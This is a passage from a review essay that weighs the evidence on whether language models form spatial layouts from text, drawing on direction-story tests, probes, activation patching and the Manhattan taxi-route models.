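The experimenters hid the study's purpose by giving participants an unrelated task and presenting the listening as a break during which the eye tracker was supposedly off. Two participants suspected that it was still on, and two closed their eyes. The other six tended to move their eyes in the direction of the scene. During the rightward story, 34 percent of their eye movements went in the two directions closest to straight right. During the control story, they moved their eyes about equally often in every direction.

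In a follow-up, 11 students listened with their eyes closed while a camera recorded the movement under their eyelids. They were not told to imagine the scenes, but they too moved their eyes more in the story's direction than in others. When their eyes moved in another direction, it was often the exact opposite, which is still along the scene's axis.

Spivey and Geng concluded that people need a spatial mental model to interpret a description of a scene. The stories their listeners heard never mention which way to look, but they contain direction words. In the rightward story, a fishing pole extends "to the right" and its line continues "off to the right", so listeners' eyes might have followed those phrases rather than a mental model of the scene. The upward story is better evidence for a mental model because it doesn't contain the word "up".

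### Four versions of each scene

In *Opening the Window of the Mind*, Jin, Gui and colleagues (2026) adapted the stories for language models. They took one story for each direction and wrote a second, in case models had memorised the published texts. The new scenes were a rocket launch (up), an old well (down), a mantel shelf (left) and a corridor (right). Each of the eight scenes had four versions, shown here in condensed form for the apartment building.

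| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | States the direction | The gaze travels upward from the doorman to the top floor. |
| Implicit | Gives positions but no direction of gaze | There is a doorman at the bottom, a woman on the 10th floor, two kids on the 29th and two people at the top. |
| Scrambled | Reorders the implicit sentences | The 29th floor might come first and the doorman last. |
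| Contradicted | Puts a false sentence before the implicit passage | "As you take it in, your gaze drifts downward." The doorman and the floors follow. |

The scrambled and contradicted versions closely match the implicit one, since they only reorder its sentences or add one. The explicit version is a looser paraphrase that averages 40 words instead of 53. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to show how well models do when the text states the answer.

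They tested four Qwen models from Alibaba (Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3.7-plus, Qwen3.6-max-preview and Qwen3.6-plus) and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, all with reasoning modes off, and collected 14,900 responses. In the main test, a forced choice, the model imagined the scene and reported whether its gaze moved mainly up, down, left or right. In the narration task, it described freely how its gaze moved. In the reconstruction task, it gave each object a pair of whole-number coordinates. For the relational question, it said where the last object introduced was in relation to the first.

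The researchers scored reconstructions with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the objects along the scene's axis with their true order. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four objects make six pairs, so one wrong pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. A completely reversed order scores −1. Narrations received the same kind of score, based on the order in which the objects first appeared.

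### High scores without a word to echo

The table shows the average results for all five models, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers report them. Guessing on the forced choice would score 25 percent.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Scrambled | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, % correct | 100 | 95.3 (84.6–100) | 97.4 (89.5–100) | 75.5 (49.9–98.3) |
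| Reconstruction, τ | 0.97 (0.87–1) | 0.99 (0.97–1) | 0.72 (0.47–0.92) | 0.94 (0.84–1) |
| Narration, τ | 0.85 (0.67–1) | 0.87 (0.74–0.98) | 0.40 (0.10–0.64) | 0.77 (0.38–0.97) |
| Relational question, % correct | – | 90.5 | – | 96.5 |

If the models relied on lexical echo, their accuracy should have collapsed on the implicit passages, but it averaged 95.3 percent. That average is slightly weaker evidence against echo than it appears, because three of the passages still contain a direction word that agrees with the layout, such as "down" in the one where climbers rappel down the canyon wall. But the models did no better on those three, and they were right in all 500 trials on the other five.

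In two of those five passages, the only direction word is misleading. In the shelf scene, the reader stands at the right end of a shelf that extends to the left, and the corridor scene is the mirror image. A model that repeated the direction word would have been wrong every time.

All the errors on implicit passages came from the train scene, where the models answered "right" in 38 of 100 trials. The train extends to the left, but its engine points to the right, so Jin and colleagues attribute the errors to the word "right". The train's movement could also explain them. In the version of the story that Spivey and colleagues printed, the train later begins to move, and an engine that points right would pull it to the right. If the models were given the same text, they may have answered with the direction someone would look while watching the train leave. When Jin and colleagues asked which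 way the scene extended, without mentioning gaze, the models answered correctly on every implicit passage, including the train.

The study is small. In 88 percent of the forced-choice conditions, a model gave the same answer all 20 times, so 20 answers from one model about one scene aren't independent results. Jin and colleagues therefore treat each combination of model and scene as one unit, which leaves 40 units and wide confidence intervals.

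They also didn't preregister the study, and they set their hypotheses and decision rules after collecting the data but before running the reported analyses. One criterion was that implicit and scrambled accuracy shouldn't differ significantly, and the difference wasn't significant (p = .36). But a small study can easily pass that test even if there is a real difference. The near-perfect scores on implicit passages are much better evidence.

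### A false sentence before or after the scene

Jin and colleagues had planned to measure how consistently a model keeps to a layout by counting how often it ignores a false direction. At first the models seemed to ignore it in about three quarters of trials. The researchers then tried adding other sentences to the implicit passage.

| Added sentence | % correct |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| A direction that agrees with the layout | 99.9 |
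| The false direction word in a remark about local politics | 90.5 |
| A false direction for the reader's gaze, before the scene | 75.5 |
| A false direction for "the overall movement" | 70.3 |
| A false direction for the reader's gaze, after the scene | 0 |

The comparison with the remark about politics shows that the direction word alone does little harm. Its position matters much more. When the false sentence came after the scene, all 800 responses followed it. Jin and colleagues conclude that models follow whichever relevant statement came last, and that the 75.5 percent doesn't measure the strength of a spatial representation.

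They are right about the first point, but models don't always prefer recent statements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 items with conflicting evidence and found a consistent preference for earlier evidence. On items where several people or things shared a name, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69 percent of the measured influence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries, compared with about a third under an even split. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that early material has a disproportionate influence when documents conflict. Both studies used longer pieces of evidence about facts, so they don't contradict Jin and colleagues' result, but they make recency a less obvious explanation for it.

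The wording of the false sentence may matter more. The question is which way "your gaze moves", and "your gaze drifts downward" directly answers it. That doesn't contradict the layout, because anyone can look down a tall building. After the full description, the sentence reads as a report of where the reader looked, so a model that repeats it may be answering correctly.

Other results support this reading. With the false sentence at the start, accuracy was 75.5 percent when the question was about the reader's gaze and 91.3 percent when it was about the scene, although the difference wasn't significant (p = .07). On the relational question it was 96.5 percent. The researchers tried the false sentence at the end only with the gaze question, so we don't know whether it would also change where a model places the objects.

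This also offers a simpler explanation for the results behind one of the paper's main theoretical claims. The false sentence lowered forced-choice accuracy but hardly affected reconstruction, while scrambling did the opposite. Jin and colleagues argue that a single underlying quantity can't produce both patterns. But the two tasks may draw on the same layout and still give different results, because a sentence about gaze should affect an answer about gaze more than it affects a doorman's coordinates.

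Even when the false sentence came first, it misled models mostly in two scenes. Models followed a false "rightward" in 52.5 percent of trials and a false "downward" in 39.5 percent, but "leftward" in only 4.5 percent and "upward" in 1.5 percent. The researchers suggest that models follow "right" and "down" more often because they already favour those directions, which are also the directions in which English is read. However, a false "rightward" appeared only in leftward scenes, and a false "downward" only in upward ones, so the study can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the scene.

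The reported percentages imply that models followed the false sentence 196 times, 184 of them in leftward and upward scenes. Only 24 of the 196 involved newly written scenes, so at least 160 must have come from the train and the apartment building. Models often answered "right" for the train even without a false sentence.

### When a forced answer looks like a belief

The models also seemed to have a strong bias toward answering "down." Two control scenes, a desktop and a view through a telescope, had no dominant direction, but the models had to choose one. They chose "down" 87 percent of the time, "right" 10.5 percent and "left" never. When the researchers let them answer that there was none, they did so 96 percent of the time, and "down" fell to 3.5 percent.

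Models never chose the extra option in 400 answers about directional scenes, so they weren't using it to avoid hard questions. They did choose it for three of four new control scenes. In the fourth, a pile of objects in a backpack, they still chose "down" 65 percent of the time, which is a reasonable answer for a pile.

A preference for the first option listed can't explain the original bias toward "down", because Jin and colleagues' prompt listed "up" first. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (Wicke and Wachowiak, 2024) did find such a preference when models were asked to match verbs with directions. Jin and colleagues' models seem to have chosen "down" to break a tie when they had to pick an answer.

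The third apparent failure was in the narrations. The researchers first treated each narration's most frequent direction word as its answer. By that measure, accuracy fell from 91.5 percent on explicit passages to 67.0 percent on implicit ones and 54.2 percent on contradicted ones. They then wrote a second scoring program with different rules, and the two programs agreed on only 60.5 percent of the narrations. Most of the disagreements arose because no single direction described the path of the imagined gaze, which could jump to a striking object and double back before moving steadily one way.

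Most of the apparent failure disappeared when scoring used the order in which narrations mentioned the objects. τ was 0.87 for implicit passages and 0.77 for contradicted ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This measure worked for only 1,165 of the 1,600 narrations, because the others mentioned fewer than three identifiable objects.

The narrations are good evidence that models remember the order of a text, but much weaker evidence that they have worked out where things are. Jin and colleagues conclude that the narrations are faithful to the layout. However, the implicit passages introduce the objects in their spatial order, so a model could get a perfect score by retelling the passage from beginning to end. Only the scrambled passages introduce the objects in a different order, and τ fell to 0.40 on those.

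Reconstructions have a similar problem, because the original prompt listed the objects in their correct order and the models could have copied it. When the researchers repeated the task with shuffled lists, scores changed little, to 0.96 for implicit passages and 0.75 for scrambled ones. This shows that the models weren't copying the list, but they may still have used the order of the objects in the passage.

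A τ of 0.72 for scrambled passages means that about one pair of objects in six is in the wrong order. That would be strong evidence that the model recovered the layout if the scrambled sentences ran in a nearly random order, but much weaker evidence if most of the objects were still in sequence.

Scrambling the sentences can also change the layout they describe. The train story puts a cargo car "five cars down" and a flat car "another six cars down". If the flat-car sentence comes first, it's no longer clear which car is closer to the engine. As with duplicate room names, a lower score may partly reflect an ambiguous description. The narrations' scores fell mostly in the borrowed stories, where τ was 0.11, compared with 0.54 in the new ones.

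### "Rappelling" without "down"

Much of the canyon scene suggests "down" without using the word. The climbers rappel, descend and fall until one reaches the canyon floor. Jin and colleagues checked the passages for "up", "down", "left", "right" and related forms such as "upward", but not for verbs like these. A model could therefore answer "down" from word associations alone, without working out the order of the climbers' stops.

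A verb alone can suggest a vertical or horizontal axis. Wicke and Wachowiak gave models 30 verbs without context and asked them to choose a direction for each. They compared the models' preferences for vertical or horizontal with those of 173 students. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 when the options were words, and GPT-4 reached 0.83 when they were arrows. The comparison covered only the axis, so it doesn't show that models can tell "down" from "up" based on a verb alone.

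Other phrases suggest a direction as well as an axis. *Acquiring Common Sense Spatial Knowledge through Implicit Spatial Templates* (2017) trained simple neural networks on labelled images to predict the relative positions of two things from phrases such as "woman riding horse". The verb and nouns make it easy to guess that the woman is above the horse, although the phrase does not state this directly.

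Models that learn only from text can pick up similar information from word order. In *Neurological Evidence Linguistic Processes Precede Perceptual Simulation in Conceptual Processing*, Louwerse and Hutchinson (2012) showed 33 students pairs of words such as "sky" and "ground", one above the other. The researchers also counted how often each pair occurred in either order in a large collection of text. Students responded faster to pairs whose order was more common in writing. When students judged whether the words were related in meaning, this frequency predicted their response times, but other people's ratings of the real-world arrangement did not. Both the frequency and the ratings predicted response times when students judged the arrangement itself.

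So a model might be able to predict the order of the launch pad, tower, cloud and sky before it reads a description of the rocket launch. The models answered all the implicit versions of the new scenes correctly, which is evidence against reliance on memorised texts. It doesn't rule out association, because a new description of a rocket launch is still about something that goes up.

In the apartment scene, the floors have the same arrangement whether someone looks up or down the building. The order of the sentences in the implicit version suggests "up". Scrambling removes that clue, yet the models still answered 97.4 percent of scrambled passages correctly. They may have inferred the direction from the layout, using the reader's position on the street, or they may have relied on how people usually look at tall buildings. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

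Semantic association poorly explains the answers about the shelf and the corridor. A clock, a vase, books and a lamp have no usual order from left to right, and the habit of reading English would favour "right" for the shelf. All 100 answers were "left". These two scenes are the study's best evidence that models use a passage's description of an arrangement.

But even in these scenes, a model might use a shortcut and answer with the opposite of the end where the reader is standing. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) shows how such a rule can mislead. A small model trained on one sentence pattern about a lake was almost perfect on three new patterns but scored 0 percent on two about the sea, where it gave the opposite of the correct direction. The water is to the west when you stand on the east shore of a lake, but the sea is to the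 east when you stand on the east shore of an island.

That model had been trained on a single pattern, so its failure isn't direct evidence about Qwen or GLM, but it suggests a useful extra test item. In this item, you stand at the right end of a sofa, and a shelf starts there and continues beyond the sofa. The shelf extends to the right, but a model that reversed the named end would answer "left".

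The answers to the relational question are another reason to suspect that association helps with vertical scenes. Across the implicit and contradicted versions, the models answered every question about upward and downward scenes correctly, but only 87 percent of those about leftward and rightward scenes. Jin and colleagues suggest that writers describe vertical relations more often and more consistently, while left and right depend on viewpoint. A model can also infer much more from familiar objects about which is above the other than about which is on the left. One of the horizontal scenes may also have an ambiguous answer, since the fishing line ends in water that is both to the right of the fisherman and below him.

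### Layouts on a single line

None of these results rules out symbolic composition, because simple arithmetic can solve most of the borrowed scenes. In the canyon, a climber makes jumps of 10, 12, 15 and 8 feet. Counting down from the rim gives these heights:

0, −10, −22, −37, −45

The minus signs give the direction, and the totals put the stops in order. The apartment building is even easier, since a model only has to sort the floor numbers. In the forced-choice task, models had to name the direction before giving a reason, so they couldn't write out a calculation first, though they could still have done one internally.

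The scenes also make it hard to tell what a map would add to an ordered list, because each layout runs mainly along one line and a list contains everything about it except the distances. Kendall's τ ignores distances, so a model that put the people on floors 10, 29 and 40 at heights 1, 2 and 3 would score perfectly. In 176 of the 1,600 original reconstructions, at least two objects were at the same point on the main axis, which τ treats as a tie rather than an error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correct order but not accurate distances, and that behaviour alone can't show how a model represents the scene in its activations.

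A harder test would require models to transform a layout as well as keep track of it. Jin and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such tasks, citing earlier work in which leading models scored near chance on mental rotation and perspective taking. The paired questions in *Seeking in Space* show that newer models do much better on at least some changes of viewpoint, but those questions came with pictures. In the corridor scene, a comparable question would be which way the objects run for someone standing at the far end and looking back at the same wall. The answer is "left", although it is "right" from the original viewpoint.

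## Whether internal spatial variables drive the answers

If a model's written answers can't show how it represents a scene, researchers have to look at its activations. But decoding an object's position from the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model's answers depend on that position.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Even the decoding step can give misleading results, because the probe is itself trained. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can memorise that "walk" is a verb. Its score may then reflect the words it has memorised rather than grammatical information in the model.

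Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe on this meaningless task. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 percent on the real labels and 95 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 2 points. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, this means we can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

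*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task can be trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on the control task fell substantially when probes used activations from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

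Spatial probes have a further problem that control tasks don't reveal. If the prompt says that the cup is above the table, a probe can succeed by detecting the word "above". Its selectivity could be high, because it hasn't memorised anything and the information really is in the activations. But this kind of success, lexical echo, only requires the activations to record the word.

### What patching and ablation add

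Patching usually copies activations from the run on a "clean" prompt into the run on a "corrupted" one that has a different answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard formula for how far the clean answer returns:

recovery = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Each P is the probability the model gives the clean answer. If the clean answer, "left", has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch, recovery is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), restoring the answer this way is evidence that the activation carries information the model needs for the task.

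In an ablation, researchers remove an activation, or replace it with an average, and check whether the model's answers get worse. If the answers don't get worse, the model may have the same information elsewhere. Worse answers may also come from general damage to the model, so in a good study the researchers also remove a random component of the same size for comparison.

Even a perfect patch can't settle whether the information is stored as a map or as a list of symbols. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes activations as sets of bindings between items and roles, which are closer to a list of symbols than to a map. A spatial example would be binding A to the role of left-hand object. On OLMo-2-13B, patches built from item-role bindings had nearly the same effects as ordinary patches.

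### Directions for "above" and "left"

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan and colleagues start from a formal definition of a spatial world model:

W = ⟨ℝ³, O, S⟩

Here ℝ³ is three-dimensional space, O is a set of objects, and S gives each object a position, such as (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) for a bag and (0, 0, 0) for a cat. If a model encodes such a space linearly, opposite relations should correspond to opposite directions in its activations, and unrelated ones to directions at right angles. Directions should also add, so that "above" plus "left" gives "above-left".

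The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using short sentences that put one household object above, below, beside, in front of or behind another. Linear probes identified the relation with 100 percent accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24, even for objects left out of training. But each sentence names its relation, so a probe only has to detect a word.

Much of the geometry appears only after a projection. In the full activations of layer 24, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left" was 66 degrees away from the vector for "above-left". That is closer than chance, since random directions in so large a space are almost always about 90 degrees apart, but still far from a match. When the researchers kept only a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, the angle fell to about 1 degree. However, dropping most dimensions can make a few vectors look more closely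 aligned than they are. The sentences about diagonals also presumably contained both direction words, which could make the vectors add up even if the model did not represent space.

The results for opposites are harder to interpret. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between "left" and "right" at layer 24, but opposite directions should have a cosine near −1. The researchers describe the pair as opposites, so they presumably reversed one vector before calculating the similarity.

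They also projected the objects' own activations into the same small space, where the objects clustered by position with a purity of 77.5 percent. It isn't clear which mention of an object they used. This matters because Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at "cup" in "cup above table" can't yet encode where the cup is.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the activation at the last token of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. Steering worked in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", which makes 74.3 percent overall. The researchers suggest that a phrase of several tokens, like "in front of", is harder to steer, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

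The bigger problem is that the edit came just before the model answered, and any answer containing the right direction word counted as correct. A vector that only made the word "left" more likely would pass this test without changing the model's representation of where any object is.

### Swapping two objects inside the model

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, avoid most of this problem by editing the objects' names in the question. Their scenes contain two or three coloured shapes, and a typical question asks whether the blue square is to the left or right of the green triangle. They studied three vision-language models and the text-only models inside them, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Only the results for the text-only models are relevant here.

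They took each object's activations, subtracted what was typical of that kind of object, and averaged the results for all the objects at each position. This gave one vector for "on the left", another for "on the right", and so on. They then used these vectors to edit the activations for both object names in the question, swapping the two objects' positions inside the model without changing the text.

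Editing the most responsive layer switched the answer in 47, 65 and 46 percent of cases in the three text-only models. Random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated from shuffled position labels had much weaker effects. The edit probably did not work by making one word more likely overall, because it pushes one object towards "left" and the other towards "right", and the two pushes should roughly cancel.

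Patching showed where the information goes. When the two prompts differed in the objects' positions, patches worked best on the description in early-to-middle layers, on the objects' names in the question in middle layers, and on the last token in late layers. In the text-only models, patching the objects' names in the description restored the clean answer in up to 73 percent of cases.

The models also need to track which object the question is about, and they often fail. On descriptions of real photographs, one text-only model answered 74.5 percent of questions correctly. But when two questions asked about the same two objects in opposite order, it got both right only 50 percent of the time. Song and colleagues found a separate direction that represents which object is being asked about, and strengthening it raised the share of pairs answered correctly to 58.8 percent.

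This is good evidence that small language models use position information from a text they have just read, but it doesn't show that they use a map. The objects could only be in a few fixed places, so a label such as "left", "middle" or "right" attached to each name would be enough. The patching results also cover only pairs that the models had answered correctly.

### The same grid in six formats

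A position variable would be more convincing if it stayed the same when the wording changed. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this with a task in which a model had to guide an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid within ten moves. The prompts gave the same information in six formats: coordinates in JSON or chess notation, grids of symbols or words, and prose organised by row or by column.

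Models did best when given coordinates in JSON. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66 percent of trials with JSON, but in at most 30 percent with a grid or prose. A 90-billion-parameter model reached it in 98 percent of trials with JSON, and the two largest models succeeded in at least 74 percent with every format. An agent that moved at random succeeded about 10 percent of the time.

Linear decoders could recover the whole grid from the 8-billion-parameter model's activations, but a decoder trained on one format failed on the others. Martorell then examined single units, the individual numbers in the activations. No unit tracked a particular cell in all six formats, but 448 tracked the agent's horizontal position in every format, 258 tracked its vertical position, and 373 responded to the edge of the grid. Another 286 units predicted whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to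 the goal, compared with 12 when the units were shuffled.

Those units may not represent position, because the six formats share more than the layout. In every format, an agent near the right edge usually has to go left, so a unit that helps produce the word "LEFT" would track horizontal position. The prompts also recorded earlier moves in the same words in every format.

Martorell's ablation results give little reason to think that the shared units matter much. With JSON, the intact model succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent without the 286 units that predicted good moves and 62 percent without the units for position. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since the same model's score with the same format was 7 points higher in the first experiment, at 66 percent.

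The model may well use position information that is specific to each format. Martorell tried to test this by removing every unit that predicted good moves in the JSON trials, but these made up 59.7 percent of all units, and without them the model could no longer produce coherent moves. The small ablation probably left other copies of the information intact, and the large one did too much damage to show whether the model uses that information.

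The 286 units were also more active when the model read everyday spatial questions, about bookshelves and filing cabinets, than when it read other questions. The model may reuse these units across tasks, or the units may respond to vocabulary, since the spatial questions were full of words like "left" and "behind". The units for position did not show this difference in activity.

### Three tasks in three languages

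An and colleagues looked for variables shared across tasks. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Arabic and limited each answer to one token, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. The three tasks were to identify the relation between two objects, someone's heading after several turns, and a point's coordinates after several movements.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the best probe's R² for relative position in the first task and for coordinates in the third. R² for heading was about zero in every row.

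| Model | Language | Relations, % | Relations, R² | Heading, % | Movements, % | Movements, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | English | 50.0 | 0.31 | 23.0 | 55.5 | 0.17 |
| | Chinese | 39.5 | 0.21 | 23.5 | 58.0 | 0.16 |
| | Arabic | 39.5 | 0.17 | 24.5 | 47.0 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | English | 49.0 | 0.37 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 0.40 |
| | Chinese | 47.5 | 0.24 | 28.0 | 52.5 | 0.46 |
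| | Arabic | 31.0 | 0.26 | 26.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | English | 4.0 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| | Chinese | 0.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| | Arabic | 3.5 | 0.27 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Llama's probe scores match Qwen's, but it answered almost no questions correctly. Poor spatial reasoning alone can't explain this, because each question had four options and the correct letter was equally often A, B, C or D, so a model that always chose A would score 25 percent. Llama probably began its answers with something other than a letter, or the scoring program misread them. In either case, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it used the spatial information the probes found.

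The paper has other problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's R² for movements is about 0.25 in the text but 0.40 in the results table. The paper lists layer 31 as the base model's best, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. One sample question moves a point to (2, 3, 0), reflects it "across the z-axis" and moves it up by one. In ordinary geometry the answer is (−2, −3, 1), which isn't among the options.

The patching experiment used pairs of movement prompts that differed in one command, such as "move left" in place of "move right". The patch may therefore have carried over the changed word rather than a position calculated from it. An and colleagues also conclude that the spatial information is transient, because patches in the final layers had little effect and probe scores fell there. But the last token's activation in the final layer determines the answer, so replacing it would change the answer.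 The weak effect suggests that they patched other tokens. Given what Song and colleagues found, the information may have moved to the last token rather than disappeared.

To test the effect of removing features, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They report that removing the top spatial features cut accuracy by 14.5 percent on movements and 29 percent on heading, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

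The result for heading is very hard to explain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered at most 28 percent of those questions correctly, so the reported drop of 29 percent can't mean percentage points. If it means 29 percent of the model's score, accuracy fell from 28 percent to about 20, or from 56 correct answers to 40, while guessing would get about 50 right. The ablation is very unlikely to have removed an ability to track heading, because the model didn't seem to have one and the probes found no trace of heading.

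The low overlap between tasks, 12 to 18 percent of features, is also weaker evidence of fragmentation than it seems. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each task and language, at the layer where the probe for that task did best. Separately trained autoencoders don't number their features the same way, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched features across them. Some of the difference between tasks could come from the autoencoders or the layers.

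### A dispute over Manhattan

The most thorough work on whether models use internal spatial variables involves models that have never read ordinary text. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The models had to predict the next move without ever seeing the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

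Predicting legal moves is a poor test of whether a model knows the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A player who picks columns at random without looking at the board will almost always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The first, compression, uses two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination. The legal continuations don't depend on how the taxi arrived, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both routes. The second, distinction, uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in one but not in the other.

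| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks did much better than the others, but it still failed half the compression tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's own error rate, looked much more like Manhattan. When the researchers forced detours by replacing three quarters of the model's moves with the legal move it gave the lowest probability, it completed only 51 percent of its routes. They concluded that the models'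 internal maps were incoherent.

*World Modeling in Transformers* re-examined the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas averaged its activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

They then "teleported" the taxi between two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but by different moves. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the direction for that intersection from the activation and added the direction for the second. In 93 percent of 200 scenes, the model chose the move that would be correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 percent of scenes when they used random intersections instead.

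The model also represented the streets internally. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's activation increased most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent.

To test how the model keeps track of the taxi, the researchers erased the position information stored at earlier moves in the ride. Their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing the same amount of random information left it at 99.8 percent. The model therefore updates a running position rather than recalculating it from the whole list of moves.

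The model also has a circular variable, called a goal compass, that encodes the direction of the destination. Setting it to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing it cut the success rate on the longest rides from 94 to 23 percent, while more than 99 percent of individual moves stayed legal. Removing a random plane from the activations had no effect on success.

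### Why a good map can produce bad routes

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the model stores its map. The directions that represent 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The true intersection usually has by far the strongest signal. But when that signal weakens and background noise grows, the model can act as if the taxi were somewhere else and choose a street that doesn't exist at the taxi's real location.

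Vafa and colleagues' tests create those conditions, since half of their test rides were at least 32 moves from origin to destination, while the typical training ride was 9 moves. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct intersection from the model's internal state at the end of both routes. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still represented where both routes ended. Its position tracking seems to fail later, during the long continuations that the test requires.

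The model has some protection against losing track of its position. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so confusing two of them often does no harm, and the model can then correct the mistake using its stored record of earlier positions.

This is convincing evidence against the claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map, but interference may not account for all its failures. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63 to 72 percent, both still far from perfect. The researchers didn't redraw the map from the repaired model's routes, so they haven't directly explained why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than a map with random errors. One possible reason is that the model's errors aren't random. More than half of the failures came late in rides that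 were still far from their destination, although those situations made up only 5 percent of the total.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion also holds up better for their other models. Beckmann and colleagues could read the next intersection along a street from the model trained on shortest paths only 24 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the model trained on random walks. Both shortest-path models still had a working compass, so a model can head in roughly the right direction without a good map of the streets.

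The experiments show that the random-walk model uses a network of intersections and a bearing to the destination. This resembles the labelled graph that Chrastil and Warren proposed for human navigation more than a set of coordinates, so even this model may not use a map in the usual sense.

Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of statements allowed the same seatings, it treated them consistently in only 21 percent of cases. The paper says no model exceeded 40 percent on this test, though its table gives 53 percent for the largest Qwen model. Given the Manhattan results, this inconsistency is weak evidence that GPT-4 had no internal representation of the seating. Repeating Beckmann and colleagues' analysis on GPT-4 would require access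 to its activations.

### Use in one task and reuse in others

The evidence that internal spatial variables drive the answers is strong for the Manhattan model and fairly strong for Song and colleagues' three text-only models. The Manhattan model learned a single city from millions of rides, so it shows what this kind of network can do but not how a chatbot handles a room it has just read about. Song and colleagues' models used newly described positions, but only to compare two objects along one axis. The largest model in which any of these researchers edited spatial variables has 12 billion parameters.

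No study has shown that models reuse the same spatial variables across different tasks. Removing Martorell's shared units made no measurable difference in the one task where he tried it, and An and colleagues' overlap figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence for or against reuse. In Manhattan, the same intersection variable determines which moves are legal and which intersection comes next, but both are part of the same task. None of these studies changed an object's position once and then checked whether answers about its direction, its distance and the route to it all changed to match.

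## Whether models' limits and errors resemble people's

Psychologists work out how people represent places from what people get right, what they get wrong and how long they take, because they can't directly change where someone mentally places an object and see whether that person's answer changes. Researchers have given language models similar tests, and some conclude that models do, or don't, handle space the way people do. That conclusion can mean several different things.

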